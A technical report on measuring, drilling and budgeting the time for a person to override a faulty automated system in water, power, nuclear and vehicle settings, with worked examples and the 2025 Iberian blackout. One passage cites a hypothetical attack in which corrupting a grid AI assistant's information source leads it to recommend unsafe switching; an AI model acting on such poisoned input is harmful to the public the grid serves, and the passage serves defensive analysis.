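# Time to safe override in automated critical infrastructure: measuring it, drilling it and setting its limits

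## What a safe override is and where its clock starts and stops

Time to safe override is the time from the start of a fault in an automated system until a person's intervention has made the process safe. Engineers need this figure wherever automation runs something the public depends on, such as a water plant, power grid, vehicle or alert system, and the plan for faults relies on a person stepping in.

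Brake assistants in trucks are meant to prevent serious rear-end collisions. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes how a car joining close in front of the truck at a motorway entrance may trigger braking that the driver does not want. Some drivers therefore switch the assistant off, and occasionally they forget to switch it on again. Switching it off is easy, but leaving it off raises the risk of an accident later in the drive.

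An override is a person's intervention that takes control from an automated system or stops it. The safe state is a condition of the process in which the fault can no longer cause the feared harm, and the fallback is how the service runs after the override. In the truck, the override is pressing a switch, the safe state is a truck that no longer slows without reason in front of other traffic, and the fallback is the driver watching the road and working the pedals.

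Much machinery is safe once it stops. *The Importance of Time*, a blog post on safety engineering by the chip maker Analog Devices, gives the example of a large motor that runs too fast. The control system stops the motor, and that is the safe state unless the motor is on an aeroplane in flight. Infrastructure has many such exceptions. Suppose, as an invented example, that a controller at a waterworks jams a chlorine pump at full output. Switching off the pump completes the override, but the chlorine already in the pipe keeps raising the concentration at the outlet for some minutes. The works is also no longer disinfecting the water it treats. Unless staff can add chlorine by hand, they must either cut off the supply or deliver water that has not been disinfected.

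AI makes this old problem larger. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to displace human labour gradually, which would leave people fewer opportunities to intervene in real time or reverse course. No one has yet quantified this forecast. AI can also introduce faults that begin without any alarm. In *SoK*, a survey of AI security in infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical case in which an attacker corrupts one of the information sources used by a grid operator's AI assistant. The assistant then recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and an operator short of time accepts it because it looks consistent with procedure.

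### The stages and their sum

The remaining definitions use the chlorine pump example. The pump jams at minute 0, and the high-chlorine alarm sounds at minute 4. The alarm is the cue, the first signal from which an operator could know to intervene. The four minutes before it are the cue delay. Training the operator doesn't shorten the delay, but a better sensor might.

The operator acknowledges the alarm within 30 seconds, then checks a second sensor to rule out a false reading. This recognition stage takes two minutes. The decision stage takes another three, while she finds the procedure and calls the shift supervisor. Execution begins at minute 9, when she sends a stop command from the control room. The command has no effect, so she walks to the pump and cuts its power at minute 14. The override latency is the total time for recognition, decision and execution, here ten minutes. The concentration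 at the outlet keeps rising for another six minutes, the settling time, and the process reaches the safe state at minute 20.

Time to safe override = cue delay + recognition + decision + execution + settling time

= 4 + 2 + 3 + 5 + 6 = 20 minutes

This sum has to be shorter than the time available, which runs from the start of the fault to the last moment at which reaching the safe state still prevents the harm. If the outlet would have passed the dangerous concentration at minute 25, the operator had five minutes to spare. That deadline is set by the physics of the process and does not depend on how fast she works. Subtracting the cue delay and the settling time from the 25 minutes leaves her 15 minutes, and subtracting a reserve from that gives the override budget, the longest override latency permitted.

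The words "could know" in the definition of the cue can change the measured override latency. If a trend display had plainly shown the rise at minute 2, the cue would move to minute 2 and the latency would be 12 minutes instead of 10, even though the event was the same. Anyone reconstructing an incident therefore has to look for the earliest usable signal, which is often not the first line in the alarm log.

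Execution time is also easy to underestimate. The US nuclear regulator (NRC, 2016) expects a plant that relies on manual actions to estimate the time for each step, down to acknowledging an alarm, verifying that a valve is open or starting a pump. The plant must also state how diagnosis, communication, travel and the work environment affect the total. If an AI model has to carry out the operator's command, its response time counts too. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, a 2026 benchmark of humanoid robots directed by language models, measured the delay per operator command. In the runs without budget management, GPT-4o-mini, a small cloud model, had a median delay of 4.4 seconds and completed 95% of responses within 13.0 seconds. In an earlier run with a Claude model and no caching of the conversation, the median rose from 17.6 seconds in the early turns to 85.0 seconds in the late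 ones. A certified protective stop acts within milliseconds. These are small models and the figures will become outdated, but an override sent through the same conversation as ordinary commands will be subject to the same delays.

The spread between 4.4 and 13.0 seconds also shows that the average response can be "shorter than the time available" even when many individual responses are not. NRC therefore requires both that the time available exceed the time required and that operators be able to perform the actions correctly and reliably within the time available.

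### Different fields, different clocks

No known standard defines time to safe override. The nearest candidate for AI is ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification that ISO's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) presents as a framework covering, among other things, the process and cost of transferring control. The proposal behind it, carried by BSI, the British standards body, calls for transfer "within reasonable time, space, energy and complexity limits". An engineer cannot test a plant against that principle. Nuclear power has gone further. ANS's standard *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) sets out how to identify, calculate, validate and track the time requirements of manual actions. It applies to nuclear plants, however, and other sectors have developed their own measures.

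In automated driving the usual measure is takeover time. BSI (2023) starts it when the vehicle issues a takeover request and ends it at the driver's first significant intentional intervention, usually on the pedals, the steering wheel or the switch that turns the automation off. The driver may not yet have completed the manoeuvre that avoids the collision, so *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) uses a separate "time to control", which ends when the driver has completed the lane change or finished slowing down. Both are compared with a "time budget", the time to collision at the moment of the request. If the budget is seven seconds and the driver first turns the wheel at second 3 and completes the lane change at second 6, the margin is four seconds by takeover time but only one second by time to control.

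Process safety time, the measure used in chemical plants and refineries, describes the process and does not include human performance. *Process Safety Time*, from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines it as the time from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* gives nearly the same definition, from the process industries' own safety standard, and notes that a hazardous event can cause harm, but whether it does depends on who or what is exposed. Part 4 of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, uses a different end point. In the definition that Analog Devices quotes from it, the clock stops when action must be complete to prevent the hazardous event. If the process keeps moving after the action, as the chlorine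 does, the two end points differ by the time the process takes to settle. The waterworks would have a process safety time of 25 minutes under the first definition and 19 under the second.

Part of that time passes before any protection can respond. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining trade magazine PTQ, separates the "time to trip", which passes before the process reaches the automatic shutdown's set point, from the response time that remains afterwards. Time to trip plays the same role for a machine as cue delay does for a person.

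Security operations centres, where analysts watch computer networks for attacks, log when somebody acknowledges an alert. *SecODD* (2026), a framework for automated cyber defence, uses such logs as evidence of human oversight. Acknowledgement time has no agreed start and stop points, so its entry in the table below uses the ordinary meaning of "acknowledge". The last column applies each clock to the same event at the waterworks.

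| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Chlorine example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover time (driving) | Takeover request | First significant deliberate intervention | 5 min |
| Operator response time (nuclear plants) | Start of the documented action sequence, here the alarm | Last required action complete | 10 min |
| Process safety time (process industries) | Failure in the process or its control system | Hazardous event, or latest time to complete the action | 25 or 19 min |
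| Acknowledgement time (security operations centres) | Alert appears (no agreed definition) | Somebody marks it as seen (no agreed definition) | 30 s |
| Time to safe override | Start of the fault | Process reaches the safe state | 20 min |

The same operator handling the same fault can produce readings from 30 seconds to 25 minutes, depending on where the clock starts and stops. A security centre's 30-second response cannot be compared directly with a nuclear crew's ten minutes, because the security centre's clock stopped before the work began. A takeover time cannot be ranked against a process safety time either, because the first measures a person and the second is a deadline. To convert one figure into another, an analyst needs the length of every stage the first clock left out, which published figures seldom include.

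Some measures that look similar start or stop the clock at different points. The OPC Foundation, which publishes standards for industrial communication, reproduces a definition of response time that runs from the actuation of a safety sensor until the actuators reach their safe state. By that definition, the clock would stop when the chlorine pump stops, although the concentration would keep rising for another six minutes. Thapa and colleagues propose "detection-to-containment latency" as a criterion for AI in infrastructure, which leaves out the time before the problem is detected. *Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G* (2026), on mobile networks, defines an intervention window that opens when a deviation becomes detectable and closes when correction comes too late. In this report's terms, that is roughly the time available minus the cue delay. The paper's results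 are in control steps, which can't be converted to seconds because the simulator gives a step no physical duration.

Even two times measured between the same start and stop points may not be comparable. NRC warns that the time intervals in the earlier edition of the nuclear standard came from validation with analogue controls and may not be accurate for digital ones.

### Who is in a position to override

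*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) distinguishes four modes of human oversight in critical infrastructure and calls the difference between approving and watching crucial. When an operator must approve each action, the system cannot proceed without her. The paper recommends this mode for high-consequence work such as restoring service after a failure. A slow approval delays the action, which is harmless as long as the process can wait. When an operator watches and may intervene, the automation continues unless she acts, so each minute of override latency is another minute in which the fault can do damage. In the other two modes, people either set goals and limits in advance or play no routine part, as when a power grid balances its load within milliseconds.

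Operator approval gives only limited protection. The operator in the grid example approved the unsafe switching, and from then on she was monitoring it like any other observer, with less reason than most to suspect an action she had just accepted.

A third position, common at night and at small utilities, is that of someone who has to be called in from elsewhere. Override latency includes the time for the call to get through, for the person to travel or log in, and for them to learn the state of the plant, which somebody on shift would already know. The NRC requires the estimate to include any time needed to call in staff beyond the minimum crew.

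*SecODD* offers a way to express such availability as a probability:

P_int(s, t) = Pr[qualified override within τ_O | s, t]

Here τ_O is the time limit, t is the time and s is the state of the automation. Depending on s, the agent may be limited to proposing actions, allowed to take actions that staff can roll back within a set time (such as quarantining a single computer), given advance permission for high-impact actions that are reviewed afterwards, or halted. Including t is useful because the same limit may be easy to meet at noon and almost impossible to meet at three in the morning. Analysts estimate the probability from acknowledgement logs, on-call records and the availability of the override channel. An acknowledgement shows only that somebody saw an alert, so counting it as a completed override makes the estimate too high.

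### A pause or a full stop

An emergency stop shuts the automated process down, and the restart can be slow and costly. Herrmann argues that people therefore avoid the button and let the process run, or find unofficial workarounds. He proposes a further option, the temporary intervention, which suspends or adjusts the automation for a limited time while the system stays active in the background, ready to resume. In the truck, a button would suspend the brake assistant for a preset time. The driver would not need to remember to switch it back on, because it would reactivate itself and signal that it had done so.

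Herrmann ranks temporary interventions in six levels by the mental effort they require of the operator. At the lowest level, the user interrupts the process and waits, like a driver who halts automatic parking until a group of children has passed. One level up, she takes detailed control for a while, and above that she changes data, thresholds or rules and has to anticipate the effects. Herrmann based the ranking on a theory of how people plan their actions and did no experiments of his own, so it suggests where decision and execution will take longer, but not by how much.

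Letting the automation resume by itself suits the truck but could be dangerous at the waterworks. The truck's brake assistant works properly but handles motorway entrances badly, and that situation passes. The chlorine controller is itself faulty, so if it resumed after a preset ten minutes, it would start the overdose again, possibly while the operator was busy elsewhere. In the first minutes she may not know whether the automation is faulty or is only handling a temporary situation badly. If she cannot tell, it should stay off until somebody has checked it. A pause should count as a safe override only if the system would stay safe after the automation resumed.

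## Working out how much time the process allows

Engineers can work out the time available before they have timed a single operator. The calculation takes four steps:

1. Name the harm, including whom or what it would reach. "Customers drink overdosed water" is more useful than "dosing fault".
2. Find the physical limit that the process must not cross, such as a concentration, a temperature or a voltage.
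3. Model how fast the process approaches that limit after the fault, from the worst starting point that could credibly occur. This gives the time available.
4. Subtract the cue delay and the settling time. The operator can have what remains, less a reserve.

It is easy to pick the wrong limit. PTQ describes a steam system that the engineering firm Fluor designed for a large refinery in the UK. Water sprays cool the steam as its pressure is reduced, and the main fault to guard against is a loss of spray water. The new pipes can take 480°C, but at the edge of the new plant the steam passes into older carbon-steel pipes with a design temperature of 280°C. The time available to respond therefore depends on the older pipes' limit, and an engineer who looked only at the new equipment would have used a limit 200°C too high.

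### Alarm point, trip point and design limit

In the process industries the result of step 3 is the process safety time, counted here up to the hazardous event. PTQ marks the points that the process passes on the way. The failure pushes a temperature, pressure or level out of its normal range. If the control system does not correct it, the reading reaches the alarm point, then the trip point, where the automatic shutdown starts, and finally the design limit. So:

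Process safety time = time to trip + available response time

The available response time has to cover the whole chain of equipment from sensor to valve. PTQ gives typical delays for this equipment. A temperature sensor inside a thermowell, a metal sleeve that shields it from the fluid, takes 5 to 40 seconds to respond. A shutdown valve takes half a second to two seconds per inch of its size, so a 12-inch valve needs 6 to 24 seconds. Large motors can take minutes to run down.

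Suppose a fault heats a pipe by 2 degrees a minute from 240°C. The alarm point is 250°C, the trip point 270°C and the design limit 280°C. The alarm sounds at minute 5, the automatic shutdown starts at minute 15, and the pipe reaches its design limit at minute 20. The process safety time is 20 minutes, but an operator who wants to avoid the shutdown has only the ten minutes between alarm and trip. Lowering the alarm point to 246°C would give her two more minutes but cause more false alarms.

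Much of the cue delay comes from the way plants detect faults. Vestal and Falin point out in *Applying Process Safety Time Concepts in Process Plant Applications* that plants usually detect a fault by sensing that a measured variable has left its normal range. The instrument registers the effect of the fault, so the fault has already been present for some time when it is detected.

According to a podcast by the safety consultancy Kenexis, the committee behind IEC 61511 is replacing the term "process safety time" with "maximum equipment response time" because engineers use the old term in too many ways. This is the consultancy's account, not an announcement by the standards body. Even if the term changes, engineers will still have to work out the operator's share of the time separately.

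### A dosing fault that leaves 45 minutes

A second invented waterworks has a tank between the dosing point and the customers. A controller fault makes the works add far too much caustic soda, a chemical that makes water less acidic. The harm is that customers receive the overdosed water, and the limit is a safe concentration at the tank's outlet. The flow peaks at 400 cubic metres an hour, and the tank always holds at least 1,200 cubic metres.

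Mean residence time = 1,200 / 400 = 3 hours = 180 minutes

But some water takes a short path through the tank from inlet to outlet, while the rest lingers in the corners. If the fastest water leaves after 0.3 of the mean residence time, the first overdosed water reaches the outlet after 0.3 × 180 = 54 minutes. The works can check the 0.3 factor by adding a harmless tracer at the inlet and recording when it first appears at the outlet.

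As with the chlorine pump, stopping the dosing does not fix the water already overdosed, so the operator also has to close the outlet valve. A downstream reservoir keeps customers supplied while the valve is closed. A sensor after the dosing point raises the alarm at minute 6 (the cue delay), and the valve takes three minutes to close (the settling time).

Time for the operator = 54 − 6 − 3 = 45 minutes

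She must therefore send the command to the valve by minute 51. The works needs to measure whether an operator can do this, and the budget will be shorter than 45 minutes once the works sets a reserve.

The 54 minutes hold only if nothing reaches the outlet earlier. In a tank whose contents mix at once, diluted overdosed water arrives there immediately and the concentration climbs along a curve:

c(t) = c_fault − (c_fault − c_normal) × e^(−t/T)

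Here T is the mean residence time, c_normal is the usual concentration of the added chemical and c_fault is the concentration in the overdosed water. If the fault multiplies the dose by ten and the limit is twice the normal concentration, the concentration at the outlet passes the limit after 180 × ln(9/8), or about 21 minutes. With the same deductions, the operator would have 12 minutes instead of 45. The time available now also depends on the size of the overdose, whereas in the first tank it depended only on the travel time. A tracer test would show which description fits the tank better.

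### Finding the latest action that still works

A nuclear reactor is too complicated for a formula of this kind. Analysts instead simulate the same accident repeatedly, delaying the operator's action a little more each time, until the action no longer saves the plant. The longest delay at which the action still works is its time window.

Prošek, Mavko and Čepin (2009), in *Estimation of Operator Action Time Windows by RELAP5/MOD3.3*, estimated how long operators have to act at the Krško nuclear plant in Slovenia. They used RELAP5, a program that calculates how water, steam and heat move through a reactor. They assumed that core damage could follow if the hottest part of the core stayed above 923 kelvin (650°C) for more than 30 minutes, or if it went above 1,348 kelvin (1,075°C) for any length of time.

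In one of their cases, the plant loses its main feedwater, which the steam generators need to carry heat away from the reactor. Backup pumps should start automatically but don't, so an operator has to start one. The reactor shuts itself down after 53 seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat, and within ten minutes the steam generators are almost empty. The researchers simulated the accident six times, starting the pump 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 minutes after the fault. The core heated up significantly when the delay exceeded 50 minutes, and 60 minutes was the longest delay that met the criteria. Operators in training simulators had needed 1 to 10 minutes to start the pump, which leaves 50 to 59 minutes to spare.

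A window found this way already allows for the settling time, because the simulation keeps running after the pump starts and a run counts as a success only if the core stays within the criteria while it cools. Subtracting a settling time from the 60 minutes would count it twice. The cue delay still has to be subtracted, because the 60 minutes start with the fault.

The spare time also changes the estimated risk. The method behind the study assumes that with ten minutes or more to spare, a colleague or the shift supervisor can notice a mistake and correct it. Without that assumption, the estimated chance that the crew fails to start the pump rises from about 1 in 4,300 to about 1 in 350, and the estimated frequency of core damage from all the accidents in the model rises from 2.5 to 4.4 per 100,000 years of operation. The researchers took the ten-minute threshold from the method and did not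 measure it.

Another case from Prošek and colleagues shows why analysts need to search separately for the worst starting point. A pipe breaks, and the high-pressure pumps that should replace the lost water fail. They tried breaks from 1.27 to 15.24 centimetres across. The larger breaks lowered the pressure enough by themselves for emergency tanks to inject water, and the smallest ones drained the reactor slowly. Among the breaks that required operators to lower the pressure, the core heated up soonest with one of 2.54 centimetres. Starting a backup feedwater pump immediately did not prevent this. The operators also had to open a steam relief valve fully, and the two actions together worked after a delay of 100 minutes but not after 120.

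The 100-minute figure needs qualification before it is used in a procedure, because the calculated temperatures are uncertain by about 200 kelvin. With that allowance, a break of 5.08 centimetres could also push the temperature past the limit, leaving much less time to act. The researchers did not pursue this because the scenario adds almost nothing to the plant's total risk.

### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

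On 28 April 2025 the electricity grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed because the voltage had risen too high. Power plants have automatic protection that disconnects them when this happens. Many of the Spanish plants were keeping the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. As these plants disconnected, the voltage rose further and caused more plants to disconnect.

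In the half hour before, the grid had gone through two spells of oscillation. The control room reconnected power lines and cut exports to France, which calmed the oscillations but raised the voltage. At 12:32:00 the voltage was still below 420 kilovolts (kV), while the upper limit for Spain's 400 kV network was 435 kV. The table takes its sequence from the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. It adds an account of the first and last seconds from *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026), which is based on the same investigation.

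| Time | Seconds elapsed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | 0 | Large wind and solar plants begin to reduce output, by about 500 MW in 48 seconds; smaller units totalling 208 MW disconnect by 12:32:57 |
| 12:32:57 | 57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW with it |
| 12:33:16 | 76 | Solar plants in Badajoz disconnect, 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | 77 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces begin to disconnect, 928 MW in about a second |
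| 12:33:19 | 79 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | 81 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | 84 | The last link to France disconnects and the system collapses |

Even an operator who had understood the danger at 12:32:00 would have had less than 79 seconds. One who took the loss of the Granada transformer as the cue would have had 22 seconds before Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism with the European grid. In that time the operator would have had to recognise the problem, decide what to do and do it, and the system would have had to settle.

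The control room had shunt reactors to lower the voltage. These are large coils that absorb reactive power, and in Spain staff connect them by hand. About 58% of their capacity was in use at 12:32, and ENTSO-E found that the operators could not connect the rest in time. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the operators had disconnected some of the reactors minutes earlier, when the oscillations pulled the voltage down. In France, about half of the reactors can connect automatically when the voltage rises quickly, according to Bialek, and the expert panel wants automatic control for others too.

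Speed alone would not have prevented the collapse. Spain and Portugal also had automatic load shedding, which cuts off consumers when the grid's frequency drops. It worked as designed but could not stop the collapse, because the overvoltage was causing the frequency to fall. Bialek adds that load shedding made the overvoltage worse by disconnecting consumers that absorbed reactive power, although the investigators found that blocking it would not have saved the grid.

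People had more time earlier in the day. Around 10:30 the voltage in part of the network had come close to 435 kV, and the grid operator had told one more conventional power station to connect, but the station did not manage to do so before the blackout. Power Magazine reports that in the panel's simulations larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Staff with hours to act could have arranged such reserves, but no one could have added them by hand after 12:32:57.

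### Common errors in the calculation

A common mistake is to use average conditions. At the second waterworks the average flow might be 300 cubic metres an hour, which gives a mean residence time of four hours, 72 minutes until the first overdosed water leaves, and 63 minutes for the operator. If the fault occurs at full flow and she uses all 63 minutes, the valve closes 18 minutes too late. Using the mean residence time at full flow, instead of the time the fastest water takes, is a worse mistake because it would allow her 171 minutes. In a note to its definition of process safety time, EEMUA asks for a response that is quick enough under worst-case conditions.

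Equipment may also trip before it reaches the limit in the rules. Spanish rules required generators to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, while the grid could run at up to 435 kV. That left almost no margin between permitted operation and disconnection. Some owners had set their protection lower than the rules allowed, so their plants disconnected earlier than a calculation from the rules would have predicted. Engineers should therefore use the trip points set on the equipment.

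Others start the clock at the alarm. If they count the tank's 54 minutes from the alarm at minute 6, they expect to have until minute 60, but overdosed water starts leaving the tank at minute 54.

The most dangerous error is to rely on a sensor that shares the fault. Suppose the dosing controller and the alarm at the second waterworks use the same acidity sensor, and it sticks at a reading that is too acidic. The controller adds more caustic soda, which looks correct on the display, and the alarm stays silent. If the next independent sensor is at the tank outlet, the cue comes at minute 54 at the earliest. The time available is then 54 − 54 − 3 = −3 minutes, so it runs out before the operator can know that anything is wrong. A separate sensor just after the dosing point would restore the original 45 minutes, provided it shares neither wiring nor calibration with the first.

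A sensor can also work perfectly but be in the wrong place to detect the problem. The Granada transformer connected a 220 kV network of wind and solar plants to the 400 kV grid. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that its protection reacted to overvoltage on the 220 kV side while the 400 kV side was at 417.9 kV, well within the limit. Small rooftop solar systems were also disconnecting, and the grid operators could hardly see them. For anyone watching only the 400 kV readings, the cue delay lasted at least until the transformer disconnected.

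## Measuring how long operators take

The second waterworks has 45 minutes between the alarm and the last useful command to the outlet valve. Its engineers need to know how long the operators take, which they can find out in five ways. The table lists them from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Method | What happens | Stages it times | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert estimate | Somebody who knows the plant names a time | None | Any delay the expert did not think of |
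| Talk-through | Operators describe each step | None, but it shows the order of the steps | Travel, stiff valves, missing keys |
| Timed walk-through | Operators go to the equipment and perform or mime each step | Execution | Recognition and most of the decision, because they already know the fault |
| Full simulator run | A crew sees the cue among other signals and has to work out a response | Recognition, decision and execution in the control room | Work elsewhere on the site, unless the trainers add a delay for it |
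| Log of a real event | Analysts reconstruct the times afterwards | All stages, including cue delay and settling time | The moment the operator understood the fault, which no log records |

A real event ranks highest because nobody staged it, but it gives only one time for one crew. A plant with no records of real events can combine a simulator run for recognition and decision with a walk-through for execution.

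Weston, Whitehead and Graves (1987), in *Recovery Actions in PRA for the Risk Methods Integration and Evaluation Program*, used nine drills at the training simulator of LaSalle, an American nuclear plant, to test how far expert judgement can be trusted. After each drill, instructors and operators rated how hard it had been to recognise the problem and to decide what to do. Ratings of the same drill often covered almost the whole scale. The recognition ratings matched the measured times only weakly, and the decision ratings did not match them at all. An analyst who has not seen the drill is unlikely to do better, since these raters had just watched or performed it.

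Estimates also tend to be too short. NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, a 2007 guide, describes a complex job that involved lining up, starting and controlling a whole water injection system. The job was estimated to take 30 minutes, but a fairly realistic demonstration took nearly 90.

### NRC's method, step by step

The 2007 guide covers fires in nuclear plants, where operators may have to leave the control room and work valves and circuit breakers by hand. The NRC wrote it for its own reviewers, and it is not binding. Most of its method would work equally well at a waterworks.

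The guide calls an action feasible if people can complete it in the time available, and one success in three attempts is enough to show that. It calls an action reliable if different crews can repeat it in time, under varying conditions, with a high success rate. One successful drill therefore shows only that the action is feasible.

The analyst next draws a timeline with four points:

- T0: the first indication of a fire.
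- T1: the crew has confirmed the fire and located it.
- T2: the crew has carried out the action and checked that it worked.
- T3: the time available runs out.

The action passes if T2 plus some extra time is no later than T3. The NRC starts this clock at the cue (T0), after the cue delay has passed. At the waterworks, T0 is minute 6 of the fault, and T3 comes 48 minutes later, when the first overdosed water reaches the tank outlet. T2 includes the three minutes the valve takes to close, because the operator has to check that it has closed.

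Operators take some actions in direct response to the fire alarm, such as pulling fuses so that a damaged cable cannot open a valve. They take others only after a symptom appears, such as a valve that has opened by itself. For actions of the second kind, NRC tells analysts to assume that the symptom appears at the worst moment, which may be while the crew is still looking for the fire. If the fire could realistically damage the equipment before operators complete a preventive action, the measured time has to include putting the equipment right.

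A waterworks faces a similar choice. It can tell operators to switch to manual dosing at any sign of controller trouble, or to wait until the readings change. The first rule helps operators decide faster but causes more unnecessary overrides.

Next, an established crew, chosen at random, demonstrates the whole response against the clock, with the minimum staffing and the written procedures. The plant should not choose its most recently trained crew or let the crew prepare. If a valve's handwheel is usually stiff, nobody should loosen it beforehand. Staff who might be at the far end of the site start from there, and if a real fire would require breathing apparatus, they wear it and talk over the radio through the mask. If a step is impossible while the plant is running, staff can time it during a shutdown, or several people can estimate its duration independently.

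If the crew takes too long, the plant can store tools closer to the equipment, add people or change the route, and then try again. It can also replace the manual action with fire barriers and automatic suppression, or argue that the calculation of the time available was too cautious. This last option is the cheapest, so a reviewer should check the new calculation carefully.

The NRC expects plants to periodically repeat the demonstration for complex actions, such as those that require operators to interpret many alarms or handle equipment delicately under time pressure.

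### How much extra time to add

A demonstration cannot reproduce everything that may happen in a real fire, such as smoke, noise, water on the floor, a locked door or a radio that fails. People also differ in strength, memory and how they react to a fire. In 2004 a panel of six experts met twice to work out how much time to add for all this. They relied on judgement because a search had found no suitable data.

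The first case was a fire that could open a reactor's relief valves. The assumed demonstration took nine minutes: five to detect and locate the fire, and four to send an operator to pull the fuses and report back. At first the experts wanted to add anything from 1 to 30 minutes. After discussing their reasons, they wanted to add 9 to 18, and most came close to doubling the original time, which would give 18 minutes, just inside the 20 available. In a longer case, two operators had to realign a cooling system after the fire had closed three of its valves. The experts' additions raised the time from 32 minutes to between 43 and 60.

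The panel settled on a factor of at least two, partly to leave some time for correcting mistakes. NRC later dropped the rule it had wanted the figure for, and the guide presents the factor only as an illustration. NRC's 2016 guidance still calls for manual actions to be both feasible and reliable.

The factor of two has a weak basis because it adds an expert estimate, the weakest kind of evidence, to a demonstration. The experts in the first case agreed only after hearing one another's reasons, and the NRC warns that a dominant member can sway such a panel. Whether doubling is enough depends on how much response times vary between crews and occasions, and a single demonstration cannot measure that variation.

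### What crews did in simulators

The NRC began paying for simulator measurements in the early 1980s. Until then, most figures for nuclear operators came from other jobs, such as flying aircraft, or from expert opinion. In *Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1984), the final report of one research programme, Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues wrote that the programme's earlier studies had recorded response times and some omitted steps, but had not established what the operators should have done or how the rest of the system should have behaved meanwhile. Anyone timing a response should therefore write down the correct action before the run begins.

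In the second part of their work, Weston and colleagues timed twelve LaSalle crews in drills based on eight severe accident scenarios, including a loss of all mains and backup power and a break in a pipe that feeds water to the reactor. Observers measured the time from a compelling signal to the start of the correct action, which covers recognition and decision but not execution. The researchers then grouped similar tasks and fitted a curve to each group. The table shows six of the ten groups. The 95th percentile, the time within which 95 of 100 responses are complete, is calculated here from the fitted curves.

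| What the crew had to decide to do | Times measured | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back up an automatic shutdown by hand | 82 | 0.1 min | 0.5 min |
| Operate a system that had failed to start automatically | 18 | 2.3 min | 13 min |
| Override an automatic system whose action threatened a critical value, such as pressure | 24 | 3.8 min | 27 min |
| Send someone to work equipment on the spot after the control-room switch failed | 15 | 7.1 min | 47 min |
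| Override a false signal when nothing showed directly that it was false | Few | 10.5 min | 25 min |
| Restore electricity supplied from outside the plant | 24 | 11.2 min | 59 min |

Crews backed up the automatic shutdown within seconds. They had practised this response, and it needed no diagnosis. Overriding an automatic system took much longer, even though the crew again only had to decide and begin. The median for a false signal was almost three times the median for the other kind of override. Times for the other kind varied more, however, so the 95th percentiles were nearly the same, which a plant would miss if it compared only the medians.

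The false-signal figures come from a single task. A backup cooling system had shut itself off because its room was overheating, and the crew had to ask someone to bypass the shutdown signal.

The drills were fairly realistic. Instructors did not interrupt, and the trainers simulated the delays of work outside the control room. Some operators ran to their tasks, asked impatiently whether a job was finished, or repeated an action that had already failed. Even so, Weston and colleagues recommended comparing simulator responses with those in real accidents, and they had not shown that the results held at other plants. A waterworks can use their method, but it needs to measure its own times.

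### The time-reliability formula

Response times usually bunch at the short end, with a long tail of slow ones. A lognormal curve often fits this pattern, which means that the logarithms of the times follow the familiar bell curve. The chance that nobody has responded in time is then:

P(no response in time) = 1 − Φ[ln(T / T½) / σ]

- T is the time available for recognition and decision.
- T½ is the median response time, by which half the responses have come.
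- ln is the natural logarithm.
- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms of the response times. It measures their spread. With σ = 0.7, about two-thirds of responses take between half and twice the median.
- Φ (phi) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the value in brackets. Any spreadsheet can calculate it.

Weston and colleagues used logarithms to base 10, so their σ must be multiplied by 2.303 before it goes into this formula.

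At the second waterworks, execution takes 5 of the operator's 45 minutes, which leaves 40 for recognition and decision. Suppose that drills with an operator on site give a median of 12 minutes and σ = 0.7:

ln(40 / 12) / 0.7 = 1.72

P = 1 − Φ(1.72) = 1 − 0.957 = 0.043, or about 4%

At night the alarm goes to an operator on call, whose median is 25 minutes, with the same σ:

ln(40 / 25) / 0.7 = 0.67

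P = 1 − Φ(0.67) = 1 − 0.749 = 0.251, or about 25%

The median has roughly doubled, but the chance of failure is six times as high. If the works has staff on site for eight hours a day and faults are equally likely at any hour, the overall chance of failure is about 18%, whereas drills held only by day would give 4%.

The formula also shows how many responses the panel's factor of two would cover. With σ = 0.7, 16% of responses take more than twice the median. Reducing that to 1% would require a σ of about 0.3. For the LaSalle crews who overrode an automatic system, σ was about 1.2, and 28% of responses would exceed twice the median. Those times came from four different tasks, which probably increased the spread. Many responses could still exceed a limit set at twice an average crew's time, and more would exceed it if the crew chosen for the demonstration happened to be quick.

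### Averages and missing responses

The mean is a poor guide to whether people respond in time. For a lognormal curve, the mean equals the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2). The on-call operator's mean is 25 × 1.28 = 32 minutes. That is below the 40 minutes available, yet she misses the deadline one time in four. Her 95th percentile is 79 minutes, almost twice the time available. A report on response times should give the median, the 95th percentile and the share of runs that missed the deadline.

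The mean also can't be calculated correctly when some runs end without a response. Suppose the works runs 20 night drills and stops any that reach 40 minutes without a decision. The operator decides in time in 15 of them. If an analyst leaves out the other 5 because they have no response time, every remaining run met the deadline, and the failure rate appears to be zero instead of 25%.

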